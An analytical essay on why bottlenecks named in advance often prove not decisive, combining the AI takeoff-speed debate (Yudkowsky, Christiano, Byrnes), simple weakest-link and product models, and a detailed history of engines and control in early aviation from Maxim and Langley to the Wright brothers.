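# Bottlenecks named in advance that proved not to be the decisive missing piece

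## What it means to name a missing ingredient in advance

Introducing Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute said that engineers who studied flight had long considered "the great obstacle in the way" to be the lack of a motor light enough to support its own weight and that of an aeroplane. Motors had since become much lighter, he said, but the problem of stability still had to be solved before they could have a flying machine.

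To name a missing ingredient in advance is to say which part of an unfinished machine or research programme is holding up the rest. People make such claims wherever they work for a long time on something hard, and the claims have been especially common in artificial intelligence (AI). Some were right, but others were confident and wrong, or only partly right, and they went wrong in different ways.

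A *bottleneck* is the part of a system that currently limits how well the whole performs. A *named ingredient* is the part, ability or method that someone says in advance is missing, whether or not it is the real bottleneck. Parts are *complementary* when each is worth little unless the others also work, like a lock and its key. An ingredient is *decisive* if supplying it, without changing the other parts, turns failure into success.

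### Lack, payoff and means

Someone who says "X is what is missing" is usually making three claims. The *claim of lack* is that X is absent or too weak. The *claim of payoff* is that supplying X will bring success, or at least a large gain. The *claim of means* is that people must supply X in one particular way.

Suppose a car won't start and a neighbour says it needs a new battery. He is claiming that the car has no charged battery (lack), that it will start once it has one (payoff), and that recharging the old one won't work (means).

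The neighbour can be right about any one of these and wrong about the other two. If the battery is flat but would take a charge, and the tank is also empty, he is right only about the lack. If the battery was charged all along but its terminals were corroded, the owner might buy a new one, scrape the terminals clean while fitting it, and find that the car starts. The neighbour is then right only about the promised payoff, because the car never lacked a charged battery and the old one would have served. If the old battery still holds its charge but is too worn to take another, and the real trouble is an empty tank, he is right only that nothing but a new battery could replace the charge if it ran out. Fitting one now would not start the car.

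The corroded terminals are the awkward case for anyone keeping score. The car started, the neighbour feels vindicated, and his diagnosis was wrong.

People also easily mistake a necessary ingredient for a decisive one. An ingredient is necessary if nothing works without it. A petrol car always needs petrol, but adding petrol is decisive only when the tank is empty and everything else works. So an engineer can prove that a goal requires X without showing much about what will happen when X arrives. That depends on the state of all the other parts at the time, which the engineer may know much less about. When the parts are complementary, the decisive one is whichever arrives last. An ingredient can also be decisive without being necessary. For example, a push downhill will start many cars with a flat battery, but there are other ways to start them.

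It also matters when someone names the bottleneck, because a claim made before success is a forecast, while one made afterwards is an explanation. A forecaster has to choose among candidates without knowing whether the list is complete. Once the thing works, people read its history as leading to the last part added and forget the other candidates. Yudkowsky (2021), a theorist of AI risk, made the related point that however suddenly AI advances, somebody will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. A fair test of forecasters therefore has to use what they said before anyone had succeeded.

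### The missing-piece argument

Naming the wrong missing ingredient wastes money and years of work in most fields, and in AI it can also mislead people about how much warning they will get. As Scott Alexander (2022) lays out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if AI improves gradually, people will see a transformation coming and have time to test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board. If it improves suddenly, most people will still think powerful AI is decades away when it appears, and its builders will need safety methods that nobody has been able to develop by trial and error.

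According to the *missing-piece argument*, AI may jump in ability when someone adds one last component to an almost complete system. The jump would be a *discontinuity*, a rise in performance far above the earlier trend.

The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* tries to disentangle versions of the argument that differ on how big the last piece is. In the "missing gear" version, the piece is small, and the machine runs once it is added, with no great breakthrough needed. The page quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a few simple gears making up 2% of a machine's mass can account for far more than 2% of its performance. His example is feral children, who grow up without the mental "software" that other children absorb from their culture. The page also quotes Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, who argues that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same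 architecture as a typical professor's. A few design tweaks might therefore bring a comparable gain in AI, and a small project could find them first through luck or a little extra talent.

In the other version, the last piece is a large insight, the "secret sauce" of intelligence. A recent example is *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across some 100 million similar units. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and it enabled humans to invent farming and rockets without any change to that design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he thinks a very powerful algorithm has yet to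 be discovered. Once a system of that kind does anything impressive, he guesses that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

Much of the case for expecting a leap, whatever the size of the missing piece, comes from the step between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a fourfold enlargement of the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, evolution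 would probably have produced one much sooner.

By 2021 he was making the point in terms of design. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, yet humans gained whole regions of ability at once, including some, such as nuclear engineering, that no ancestor ever practised. He concluded that there must be some designs for a mind that a modest change would make enormously more capable. He also sketched how this might happen in a machine. Chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, and memory for both events and skills, and adding some reflection produces a human. A machine built that way could then run on a hundred times the hardware.

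Small causes do have effects like this in systems with feedback, and Yudkowsky uses the nuclear reactor as his model. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, and *k* is the ratio of each generation's size to that of the one before. After *n* generations there are *kⁿ* times as many neutrons. Over 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if *k* is 0.999 but grow to about 22 billion if *k* is 1.001, so a 0.2% change in *k* separates a dying reaction from a runaway one. Whether intelligence has such a threshold is disputed.

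The chimpanzee case is weaker evidence for a *single* missing piece than it first looks, partly for reasons Yudkowsky himself gives. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he credits the human brain with a "whole bag of design improvements", one leading to another. Getting better at modelling others, for instance, led to better modelling of oneself. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he grants that evolution cannot literally have been missing a gear, because every ancestor of ours had to be a working animal, whereas an engineer can leave a machine half-built. He adds that if a final set of changes did bring a sudden leap, one still has to ask what they were.

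Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also discusses at length a rival explanation for much of the gap. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk, so knowledge accumulates across people and centuries. Crediting more of the Moon landing to this accumulation leaves less to credit to the design of the individual brain. And if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a lineage crosses only once, a better mind design need not bring a second gain of the same size. Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed thresholds of this kind, but he doubts that they have crossed all the big ones, since no human can yet copy a skill straight into another head or rewrite the workings of their own brain.

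Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of a technology than the technology itself, so if many people are trying and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build it first. Before there is incredibly powerful AI, then, there should be AI that is merely very powerful, and that AI will already be changing the world. From this he made a forecast that people can check, that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

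Christiano answers the apparent counterexample of chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not optimising them for science, technology or culture, which their lives reward only incidentally. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. People who build AI want it to be useful, so they will make such changes as soon as they can find them. Alexander compares the chimpanzee case to a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales go from almost nothing to millions on the day it opens one, but only a company strangely indifferent to profit could have waited so long.

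Yudkowsky did not dispute that worse versions come first, but he denied that they have a proportionate share of the effect. A system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. The Wright brothers' prototypes before the powered Flyer were not machines that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky also called Christiano's reply about what evolution was optimising an argument from ignorance, saying that Christiano gave a reason why AI might develop differently from hominids and then assumed that "differently" means smoothly.

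A discussion on the Alignment Forum, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, addresses the more central question of whether the human jump happened because evolution took an odd path through possible minds or because usefulness changes abruptly between similar minds. The beginnings of culture, for example, may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. If abilities are complementary in this way, engineers could meet the same jump however hard they optimise. Christiano's argument depends on the first explanation. Quintin Pope sides with him in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attributing the jump to causes peculiar to evolution.

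Human intelligence evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, and we can't tell from one case which of the two explanations is correct. Alexander came to think that we shouldn't rely too heavily on the chimpanzee analogy, and that seems right. But the rule that worse versions come first is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if the parts are complementary, a version that lacks one of them may be almost useless and so give little warning.

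### Two opposite uses

Even if Yudkowsky is right that a leap lies ahead, his argument supports only the claim that some unknown ingredient would produce it. A forecaster who has a particular ingredient in mind needs separate evidence for it.

Forecasters name particular missing ingredients to support two opposite predictions. Some say advanced AI is far off because X is missing. This argument holds only if AI lacks X and can't do without it, and X will take a long time to supply. It doesn't depend on AI improving sharply as soon as X arrives. Others predict that AI will improve sharply once someone finds X. For that to happen, the rest of the system must already be good enough, but the forecast can leave the date of the discovery open.

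The same person can consistently predict that human-level AI is far off because it lacks some ingredient X, and that progress will leap once X arrives. Byrnes, for example, expects that language models will never reach human level, whatever their developers add to them. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away and expects it to arrive abruptly. The two predictions fail in different ways. If AI can manage without X, or gets it as a by-product of other work, the first prediction overestimates how long human-level AI will take. If X is necessary but not decisive, X will arrive and very little will happen, so the second prediction will be wrong.

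## Why removing one bottleneck may change little

At the Paris Exposition of 1900, the engineer Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed a lathe making heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the limit had been about 22. They had made the cutting tool from a new alloy, high-speed steel. Most workshops couldn't take advantage of it because their machines could neither stand the strain nor drive the work fast enough. Rosenberg (1969) recounts in *The Direction of Technological Change* that toolmakers had to redesign the frames, gearing and controls before workshops could get the full benefit of the new steel.

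Two simple models show why a better part can achieve so little by itself, and when it will achieve a lot.

### The weakest link and the product

In the *weakest-link model*, each part of a system has a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), and the score of the whole system equals that of its lowest-scoring part. Rosenberg's example of a good amplifier wired to a poor loudspeaker roughly fits this model, because the listener hears only what the loudspeaker can deliver.

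In the *product model*, the whole equals all the scores multiplied together. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) is built on this model and takes its name from the component whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer scores each task by the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker has done it. A score of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. Quantity can't make up for quality in his model, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

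Take a system whose five parts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Change | Weakest-link model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Perfect the strongest part (0.9) | 0.2 | 0.029 |
| Perfect the weakest part (0.2) | 0.3 | 0.130 |
| Perfect the two weakest parts | 0.6 | 0.432 |
| Perfect every part except the weakest | 0.2 | 0.200 |

Perfecting the strongest part does nothing in the weakest-link model and adds 11% in the product model. Perfecting the weakest part is the best single repair in both, but the weakest-link result rises only from 0.2 to 0.3, because the next-worst part then limits it. The product grows fivefold but is still only 13% of what perfect parts would give. Someone tracking the growth rate would call that a breakthrough, even though someone waiting for the machine to work might not notice it. So anyone who predicts a benefit from removing a bottleneck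 needs to specify whether they mean a large improvement or a working system.

The order of repairs matters too. If engineers perfect the 0.2 part first, the whole gains about 0.1 in either model, but if they perfect it after all the others, the whole rises from 0.2 to 1 and the same part is decisive.

Kremer also shows how a bottleneck can keep the rest of a system from improving. If the quality of work halves in each of two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%. The reward for doing any of the other tasks better also falls by 75%, so workers in those jobs have less reason to acquire skill. They may still lack that skill when somebody removes the bottleneck.

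### How much to expect from fixing the right part

Suppose a forecaster has correctly identified the weakest of *n* parts but knows nothing else about them, and that each part's score is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, and by symmetry each gap has the same average length, 1/(*n* + 1). In the weakest-link model, perfecting the weakest part raises the whole from the lowest score to the second lowest. The expected gain is therefore one average gap, 1/(*n* + 1), which is a quarter with three parts and an eleventh with ten.

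The product model gives a slightly larger expected gain than the previous model with three parts (0.275) and a far smaller one with ten (less than 0.005). With ten parts, the average result rises from about 0.001 to about 0.0055, even though the forecaster has named the right part.

Removing one bottleneck brings a large improvement when every other part is already good. If the weakest of five parts scores 0.2 and the others all score 0.95, perfecting it raises the whole from 0.2 to 0.95 in the weakest-link model and from 0.16 to 0.81 in the product model. James Watt's steam engine seems to have been such a case. It needed a closely fitting piston, but at first nobody could bore a cylinder accurately enough. Watt's first cylinder was tin hammered into shape around a block of hardwood, with felt, paper and oiled rags stuffed into the gaps. According to Rosenberg, the engine became commercially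 practical with the use of John Wilkinson's boring mill, which cut cylinders to the required precision.

Such cases are very rare with random scores. The chance that at least nine parts out of ten score above 0.8 is about four in a million. These odds don't apply to a real project, because engineers will have spent years improving the parts, and the scores depend heavily on which parts they worked on. Rosenberg found that firms persistently work on whatever they consider the tightest constraint at the time. If they judge it well, the lowest scores rise first and the parts end up roughly level, so improving any one of them does little. With five parts at 0.5, perfecting one leaves the weakest-link result at 0.5 and raises the product only from 0.03 to 0.06.

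One part lags far behind the rest only if it has resisted people's efforts to improve it, as Watt's cylinder did, or if they have overlooked it. Anyone who says that X is decisive should therefore be able to explain why X alone is still so bad. In his reply about chimpanzees, Christiano relied on the second explanation, neglect.

The historical record counted so far fits this picture. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the research group AI Impacts of arguments for a sudden jump on the way to human-level AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, the advance equals. The group had verified only around five advances worth more than ten years, though it had not finished looking. Its count also excludes the first step up from zero on any measure, which is a serious gap here because a machine that had never worked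 before would show its jump in that step.

### A bottleneck belongs to a design

Both models describe a single design, but people with a goal can usually choose among several and use the one that performs best. Suppose design A has a part at 0.2 and design B already scores 0.5 overall. Raising A's weak part to 0.4 makes no difference to users, because in either model a system can't score higher than its worst part. Improving A matters only once its overall score passes 0.5.

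*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* sets out a theory of national income with two opposing effects. Inputs to production are complementary, so a problem anywhere in a production chain can cut output substantially. But consumers can easily substitute one finished good for another, so total output depends disproportionately on the goods the economy makes best.

A change of design can make a bottleneck irrelevant, as it did for steamboats on the Mississippi. After succeeding on the Hudson, Robert Fulton took his design west. It had an efficient low-pressure engine with a condenser, in a long, narrow hull that sat deep in the water. According to the historian of technology Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Fulton had given up his monopoly by 1818. Local builders had beaten him with broad, shallow boats and less efficient high-pressure engines.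 These engines were lighter, had no condenser for the muddy water to foul, and burned wood, which was cheap there. An engineer who had studied only Fulton's boats could have correctly said that they needed a condenser that tolerates mud, but the local boats succeeded without any condenser.

The best design also depends on how good the available parts are. In Kremer's model, firms choose between simple technologies and complex ones, which are worth more if everything goes right but offer more chances for mistakes. Suppose a ten-task product is worth 1 when perfect and a three-task product is worth 0.5. If workers score 0.9 at every task, the simple product is worth slightly more, at 0.36 compared with 0.35. If they score 0.95, the complex product is worth more, at 0.60 compared with 0.43. A general improvement in quality can therefore make a neglected design the best one, even if nobody supplies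 a missing piece.

Switching from one design to another need not produce a jump either. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread quickly to many machines but on each one replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

### Four ways to name the wrong bottleneck

The models suggest four ways in which a named bottleneck can turn out not to be decisive.

The part may already have been good enough, like the one at 0.9 in the example. Often it was inadequate when people first named it, but they kept repeating the claim after it had improved. This happened with engine power in early aviation.

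Alternatively, several parts were lacking. The forecaster then correctly identifies a missing part but overestimates how much fixing it will help. In the earlier example, perfecting the 0.2 part still leaves the result limited by the 0.3 part. Japan's Fifth Generation project built the computers its founders had asked for to run logic programming (writing programs as logical statements from which the machine derives answers), but the leap they expected in AI did not follow.

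People can also fill a real and important gap by means other than the one proposed. Kremer notes that McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War, German chemists perfected a way of fixing nitrogen from the air. In such cases the promised success may well follow, and only the claim about how to achieve it is wrong. The Cyc project set out to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and language models later learned much of it from ordinary text.

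Finally, another design may not need the part at all, as the western steamboats did not need a condenser.

The same advance can count as supplying a missing ingredient or as succeeding without it, depending on how broadly the ingredient was described. Language models supplied much of what Cyc was meant to provide if that was common-sense knowledge, but they did without it if it was a large store of hand-written facts and rules. A forecaster who names the ingredient loosely can claim either result as a success, so the original wording matters.

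Some of these failures are also hard to tell apart at the time. When an ingredient arrives and little changes, that part may have been fine already, other parts may be holding the system back, or a rival design may still be ahead. Engineers can sometimes learn more by making a part slightly worse. In the weakest-link model, this lowers performance only if the part is the real bottleneck. But in the product model, a 10% cut to any part lowers performance by 10%, so the test would make every part look equally responsible.

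### Reverse salients and imbalances

Hughes used the term *reverse salient* for a lagging component that holds back a system and draws inventors' effort. He took it from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, in which the instructor used it for a German bulge into the French line that the French then concentrated on removing. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1985 American Heritage interview, his example is the filament in Edison's electric light, which burned out too soon for the rest of the lighting system to develop. He preferred the term to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid and simple for a front that moves forward and back unevenly.

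Rosenberg asked why inventors work on one problem and not another. He argued that the wish to cut costs can't explain it, because it applies to every cost equally, whereas an imbalance between connected parts points to a definite problem. In the 1890s, bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a fast new tool, but drilling the inside was still slow. A drill with an oil channel that cooled the cutting edge brought the two operations back into balance. In the English cotton industry, the flying shuttle sped up weaving and created a need for faster spinning. The new spinning machines then made yarn faster than weavers could use it, until the power loom was introduced.

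Both ideas concern where effort goes, not how much the whole system will gain. A component can attract many inventors because its failures are easy to see, while something less visible limits the system just as much. The size of an imbalance also doesn't determine how large the resulting improvements will be. Rosenberg notes that toolmakers adapting their machines to high-speed steel went well beyond what the steel required, for example by developing gear changes that let the operator alter the speed with a lever.

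Most of these examples also come from systems that already worked. In a factory with fast drills and slow lathes, workers can see the queue in front of the lathes. People trying to build something for the first time have no such queue and must infer the bottleneck from failures that may have several causes at once. Rosenberg's inventors therefore had better evidence about their bottlenecks than most forecasters who name a missing ingredient before anything works. Rosenberg also warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

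### Where the models mislead

The biggest weakness of both models is that real parts don't have scores on a common scale. Nobody can say whether an aircraft's controls are better or worse than its engine in the way that 0.3 is worse than 0.6. The choice of scale can even decide which part is weakest. If two parts score 0.5 and 0.6, the first is the bottleneck. But if another engineer uses a stricter measure that squares the second part's score, that score drops to 0.36 and the second part becomes the bottleneck, even though the machine hasn't changed.

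One sensible way to score each part is by how well the whole would work if all the other parts were perfect. Managers of a factory that already makes the product can estimate something like this from the value lost to each kind of mistake, which is close to how Kremer defines quality. Before a first success, the scores are guesses because nobody has seen the other parts working well.

The number of parts also depends partly on how they are counted. Kremer points out that a waiter's job can count as one task with a score of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving and collecting the money) with scores of about 0.99 each. The product is the same either way, but the weakest link rises from 0.97 to about 0.99. The expected gain of 1/(*n* + 1) also depends on the count, so a sceptic can shrink it by dividing the system into more parts. The formula illustrates how complementary parts behave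 and shouldn't be used to estimate the gain for any actual technology.

Improving one part can also create a bottleneck in another, which the examples above leave out because they change one score and hold the rest fixed. Hughes describes how iron hulls and electric motors improved ships but made their magnetic compasses unreliable, just when longer-range guns made compass errors more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded by developing the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect.

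A poor part does less damage to the whole when it has a backup. An aircraft with two pilots can survive the failure of one, and Kremer treats such arrangements as needing a different model. People can also back up a machine. AI Impacts considers an argument that applies the weakest-link model to AI: a system must reach a minimum level in every skill before it can replace a human at a task, and by then it will be far better than humans at some of those skills. The group replies that a machine rarely has to replace the human all at once, since drivers already use computers to navigate while steering themselves. It concedes that some strengths can't be shared this way, since a human driver can't use the fast thinking of a computer that can't drive safely.

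A smoothly rising score can also hide a threshold. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island, so a small gain in one part can make something entirely new possible. AI Impacts doubts that such thresholds often produce jumps in economic value, because builders who can see a large prize will spend heavily to reach it, and the cost offsets much of the gain. That is plausible where people know the threshold is there, but otherwise they have no reason to spend in advance.

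The real bottleneck may also be missing from the list of parts. Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities and 10 different frequencies, and its electricity was expensive compared with Chicago's. Legislation held London back by keeping electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments, some of them medieval. Improving the generators would not have removed this restriction, and by Hughes's account the power stations were already very well designed.

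## Engine power in early aviation

When Octave Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture in 1901, he said that the lightest steam engine fifteen years earlier, a marine engine, had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Gas engines had weighed much more, and a locomotive had weighed 200 pounds per horsepower. By 1901, he said, steam engines were down to 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines to between 12.5 and 15.

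The aeroplane that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in 1903 ran on about 12 horsepower and weighed roughly 750 pounds with its pilot. At 60 pounds per horsepower, the engine alone would have weighed 720 pounds. So the engineers who looked into flight in the 1880s and gave up because they had no light enough motor were right that they lacked one.

Wright also explained in the lecture that a weak engine is a worse problem in the air than on water. The power a boat needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a boat that travels at 40 miles an hour on 1,000 horsepower can travel at 4 miles an hour on one horsepower. He estimated that a flying machine that travels at 50 miles an hour on 1,000 horsepower would need at least 500 to stay up. Aeroplane builders therefore could not start with small engines and improve them gradually, as boatbuilders could.

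### Who said that only the engine was missing

The engine was therefore a real bottleneck when people first named it, but statements from the time that nothing else was missing are harder to find. The plainest statement of that view came much later. In *Progress in Aircraft Engines*, Ricardo (1930) wrote that people who studied aerodynamics in the nineteenth century knew flight was possible and realised that it "awaited only the development of a prime mover of sufficiently light weight". Ricardo, however, was an engine designer writing 27 years after the first flight.

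Chanute's remark about engineers is also second-hand, since he was describing people who had looked briefly at the subject and left it. His own view in *Aeroplanes* (Chanute, 1893) was more careful. He called a light engine "probably the most important problem to solve", but also listed others, including control in the air, balance at every speed, and safe ways to take off and land. People who name bottlenecks often fail to change their diagnosis when the facts change, but by 1901, with much lighter engines available, Chanute had moved stability to the top of his list.

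### Maxim's machine on rails

The engine that Chanute praised in 1893 belonged to Hiram Maxim, inventor of the Maxim machine gun, who was building an enormous steam-powered aeroplane in England. Maxim says in *Natural and Artificial Flight* that he planned a machine of about 5,000 pounds that would need some 250 horsepower to fly at 35 miles an hour. Many parts proved too weak, and stronger ones added about 2,000 pounds. But the engines could deliver 360 horsepower, and the propellers gave more than 2,000 pounds of thrust.

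Maxim ran the machine along 1,800 feet of railway track to measure its lift before risking free flight. In February 1893, with the engines at about half power, the front wheels rose off the track, followed by a pair of heavy iron wheels he had added to hold the machine down. When he stopped the engines, one wheel sank into soft earth and a gust tipped the machine over. He later used an upper rail to restrain it, and in an 1894 run the machine pulled up against that rail so hard that an axle gave way.

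Maxim had thought about control. His machine had horizontal rudders at the front and back for steering up and down, and he angled the outer wings so that it would right itself if it tilted. He meant to turn by running one propeller faster than the other. He also wanted a gyroscope to work the rudders, because steering by hand would demand constant attention and instant reactions. But he had tried none of this in free flight, and his own measurements already gave reason for doubt. In an 1892 letter that Chanute printed, he reported that in a side wind of only five miles an hour, one side of the machine had lifted a ton while the other would not lift more than 100 pounds. In the same letter he wrote that everything was now assured except the air resistance of the framework.

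A year later a newspaper correspondent quoted him as saying, "Propulsion and lifting are solved problems; the rest is a mere matter of time."

After his machine had lifted its own weight, Maxim wrote that the next question was how to steer and control it in free flight. Testing this required a much larger field, and he thought such experiments too expensive for a private individual. He had spent $100,000 by the time he gave up. He never flew the machine freely, so nobody knows how it would have behaved. His trials show that solving the engine problem almost completely was not enough to produce a working aeroplane.

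### Langley's two launches

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, came closer to a proper test. He had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896, and a board of the US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a full-sized flying machine, which he called an "aerodrome". He couldn't obtain a suitable engine, so his assistant Charles Manly built one. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) describes a petrol engine with five cylinders arranged like the spokes of a wheel. In three tests it ran for ten hours at 52.4 horsepower.

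The engine produced more power than the aerodrome needed. With two of its five cylinders dead, it still gave about 25 horsepower, which Manly thought enough to keep the machine going. Full power also strained the frame, which Langley's team had designed for 24 horsepower at most. In one workshop test, both propellers twisted off their shafts. Manly spent nearly a year dealing with broken shafts, bearings and propellers before he trusted the machine to fly.

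On 7 October 1903, Charles Manly sat in the aerodrome as a launching car carried it down 60 feet of track on top of a houseboat on the Potomac. At the end of the track he felt a jerk, and the machine pointed steeply downward. He turned the tail control as far as it would go, but it had no effect, and he crashed into the river.

That day Manly told reporters that the balancing, which he had based on tests of the models, had "proved to be incorrect". After his workmen examined the launching car, he blamed the launch instead. A pin on the front guy-post, which held the wires bracing the wings, had apparently caught in the car, pulling the nose down and twisting the front wings out of shape. A photograph taken just after the launch shows the post bent backwards by 30 degrees, which is fairly good evidence for his second explanation.

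He tried again on 8 December, at dusk and in a gusty wind, with blocks of ice floating in the river and no money left to wait for spring. This time the tail seemed to drop onto the track before the machine had left it. The rear wings collapsed, and the aerodrome reared up until it was vertical, then fell on its back with Manly underneath. He tore himself free of his jacket, swam clear and came up against a block of ice. His best guess was that part of the rudder's mounting had broken and caught in the launching track, but he admitted that the cause remained partly a mystery.

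The machine's structure may also have been at fault. Major Macomb, who watched both attempts for the War Department, also thought that something had gone wrong with the launch, but he reported that the need to save weight had left the machine "delicate and frail" and unable to stand any unusual strain. Langley and Manly deny that it was weak. In a workshop test, four men had jumped up and down on the middle of the frame without bending it noticeably, and a photograph of the second crash shows the main frame nearly intact. The same photograph shows broken ribs in three of the four wings, and Manly attributed this damage to the botched launch. He may have been right, but a strong frame doesn't prove that the wings would have held. Manly, who wrote this part of the memoir, was also not a neutral witness, since he had built the engine and piloted the machine.

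In 1914 the Smithsonian had Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft builder who was fighting the Wrights over patents, rebuild and test Langley's aerodrome. He made short hops with it from a lake at Hammondsport, New York, and the Smithsonian presented them as proof that the original could have flown in 1903. But Curtiss had altered the wings, their bracing and the controls, and he took off on floats instead of using Langley's launching gear. In 1942 the Smithsonian published a list of the changes and withdrew its claim. The trials show only that a machine much like Langley's could get off the water after Curtiss had modified it with the benefit of ten more years of progress in aviation.

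Whichever explanation is correct, the engine wasn't at fault. Witnesses to both attempts said it was running perfectly. After a clean launch, Manly, who had never flown, would have been piloting a machine that Langley expected largely to balance itself. It might have flown straight for a while in calm air, but nobody had shown that Manly could have kept it upright in a gust.

### What the engines weighed

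The three engines are hard to compare because their builders did not always weigh the same things. Maxim's figure of 640 pounds for his pair of steam engines, from a passage of his quoted in *I. The Vertical Type*, excludes the boiler. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, a 1971 Smithsonian study, gives 140 to 180 pounds for the Wrights' engine and warns that recorded weights sometimes include accessories and sometimes don't. His figure for the power they used on the first flight, 12.05 horsepower, is firmer. Orville calculated it by turning the same propellers with a later engine whose output the brothers had measured.

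| Engine | What the weight covers | Pounds | Horsepower | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, steam | Engines only | 640 | 363 | 1.8 |
| Maxim, steam | Boiler, condenser, pumps and water as well | up to 3,960 | 360 | up to 11 |
| Manly, petrol | Engine only | 124 | 52.4 | 2.4 |
| Manly, petrol | Whole power plant with cooling water | 207 | 52.4 | 4.0 |
| Wrights, petrol | Engine, with varying accessories | 140–180 | 12 | 12–15 |

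On any reading, the Wrights had the heaviest engine for its power. The contrast is even greater for the whole machine. Langley's aerodrome weighed about 14 pounds per horsepower and Maxim's machine 19, but the Wrights' machine, the one that flew, weighed more than 60.

Hobbs thinks Manly's work can't be meaningfully compared with the Wrights', because Manly was trying to build an extraordinarily light engine while the Wrights wanted a usable one quickly and cheaply. That is fair as a judgment of their skill as engine builders, but the difference in aims is still informative, since the Wrights had calculated that an ordinary engine would be enough.

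*The Early History of the Airplane* reprints an article in which Orville Wright describes how the brothers got their engine. Late in 1902 they asked a number of motor builders for an engine of 8 horsepower weighing no more than 200 pounds. That allowed 25 pounds per horsepower, far more than Chanute's figures for the engines of 1901. Most of the builders were too busy. One offered a 135-pound motor rated at 8 horsepower, but the brothers doubted the rating and decided to build their own with their mechanic, Charles Taylor. They had a rough version running six weeks after they began the design. The finished engine gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and settled at 12 within a minute. The brothers were delighted, though Orville later concluded that an engine of that size should have given more than twice as much.

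So two bicycle makers with almost no experience of engines could build a good enough one at the first attempt in a few months, which makes it hard to call the engine the thing holding back flight in 1903. Its power still mattered. Chanute visited their camp that autumn and told them that machinery usually loses about 20% of its power in transmission. They had allowed for 5%, and a 20% loss would have more than used up their margin. They measured the friction by hanging bags of sand from a drive chain, and the result agreed with their own figure. The engine was just powerful enough, but it would not have been if the other parts had wasted more of its power.

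### Learning to balance first

The Wright brothers divided experimenters into two schools: Langley and Maxim concentrated on powered flight, and the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal and his followers, including Chanute, on soaring. The brothers preferred the second school, partly because they disliked the waste of putting expensive machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage.

In the 1901 lecture Wright sorted the difficulties into three classes: the wings, the engine and its propellers, and balancing and steering in the air. He thought the first two were already solved "to a certain extent". As evidence he cited an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that had lifted itself and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. The printed text dates the machine to 1884 but also says nearly eight years had passed since, so the date must be a misprint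 for 1894.

Wilbur Wright thought that the problem of balance remained unsolved mainly because nobody had practised enough. Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, but the brothers estimated that these added up to only about five hours in the air over five years. Wilbur remarked that nobody would let a cyclist ride through a crowded street after five hours' practice taken ten seconds at a time. The Wrights planned to tether a glider in a steady wind, like a kite, with a man on board, so that they could practise for hours.

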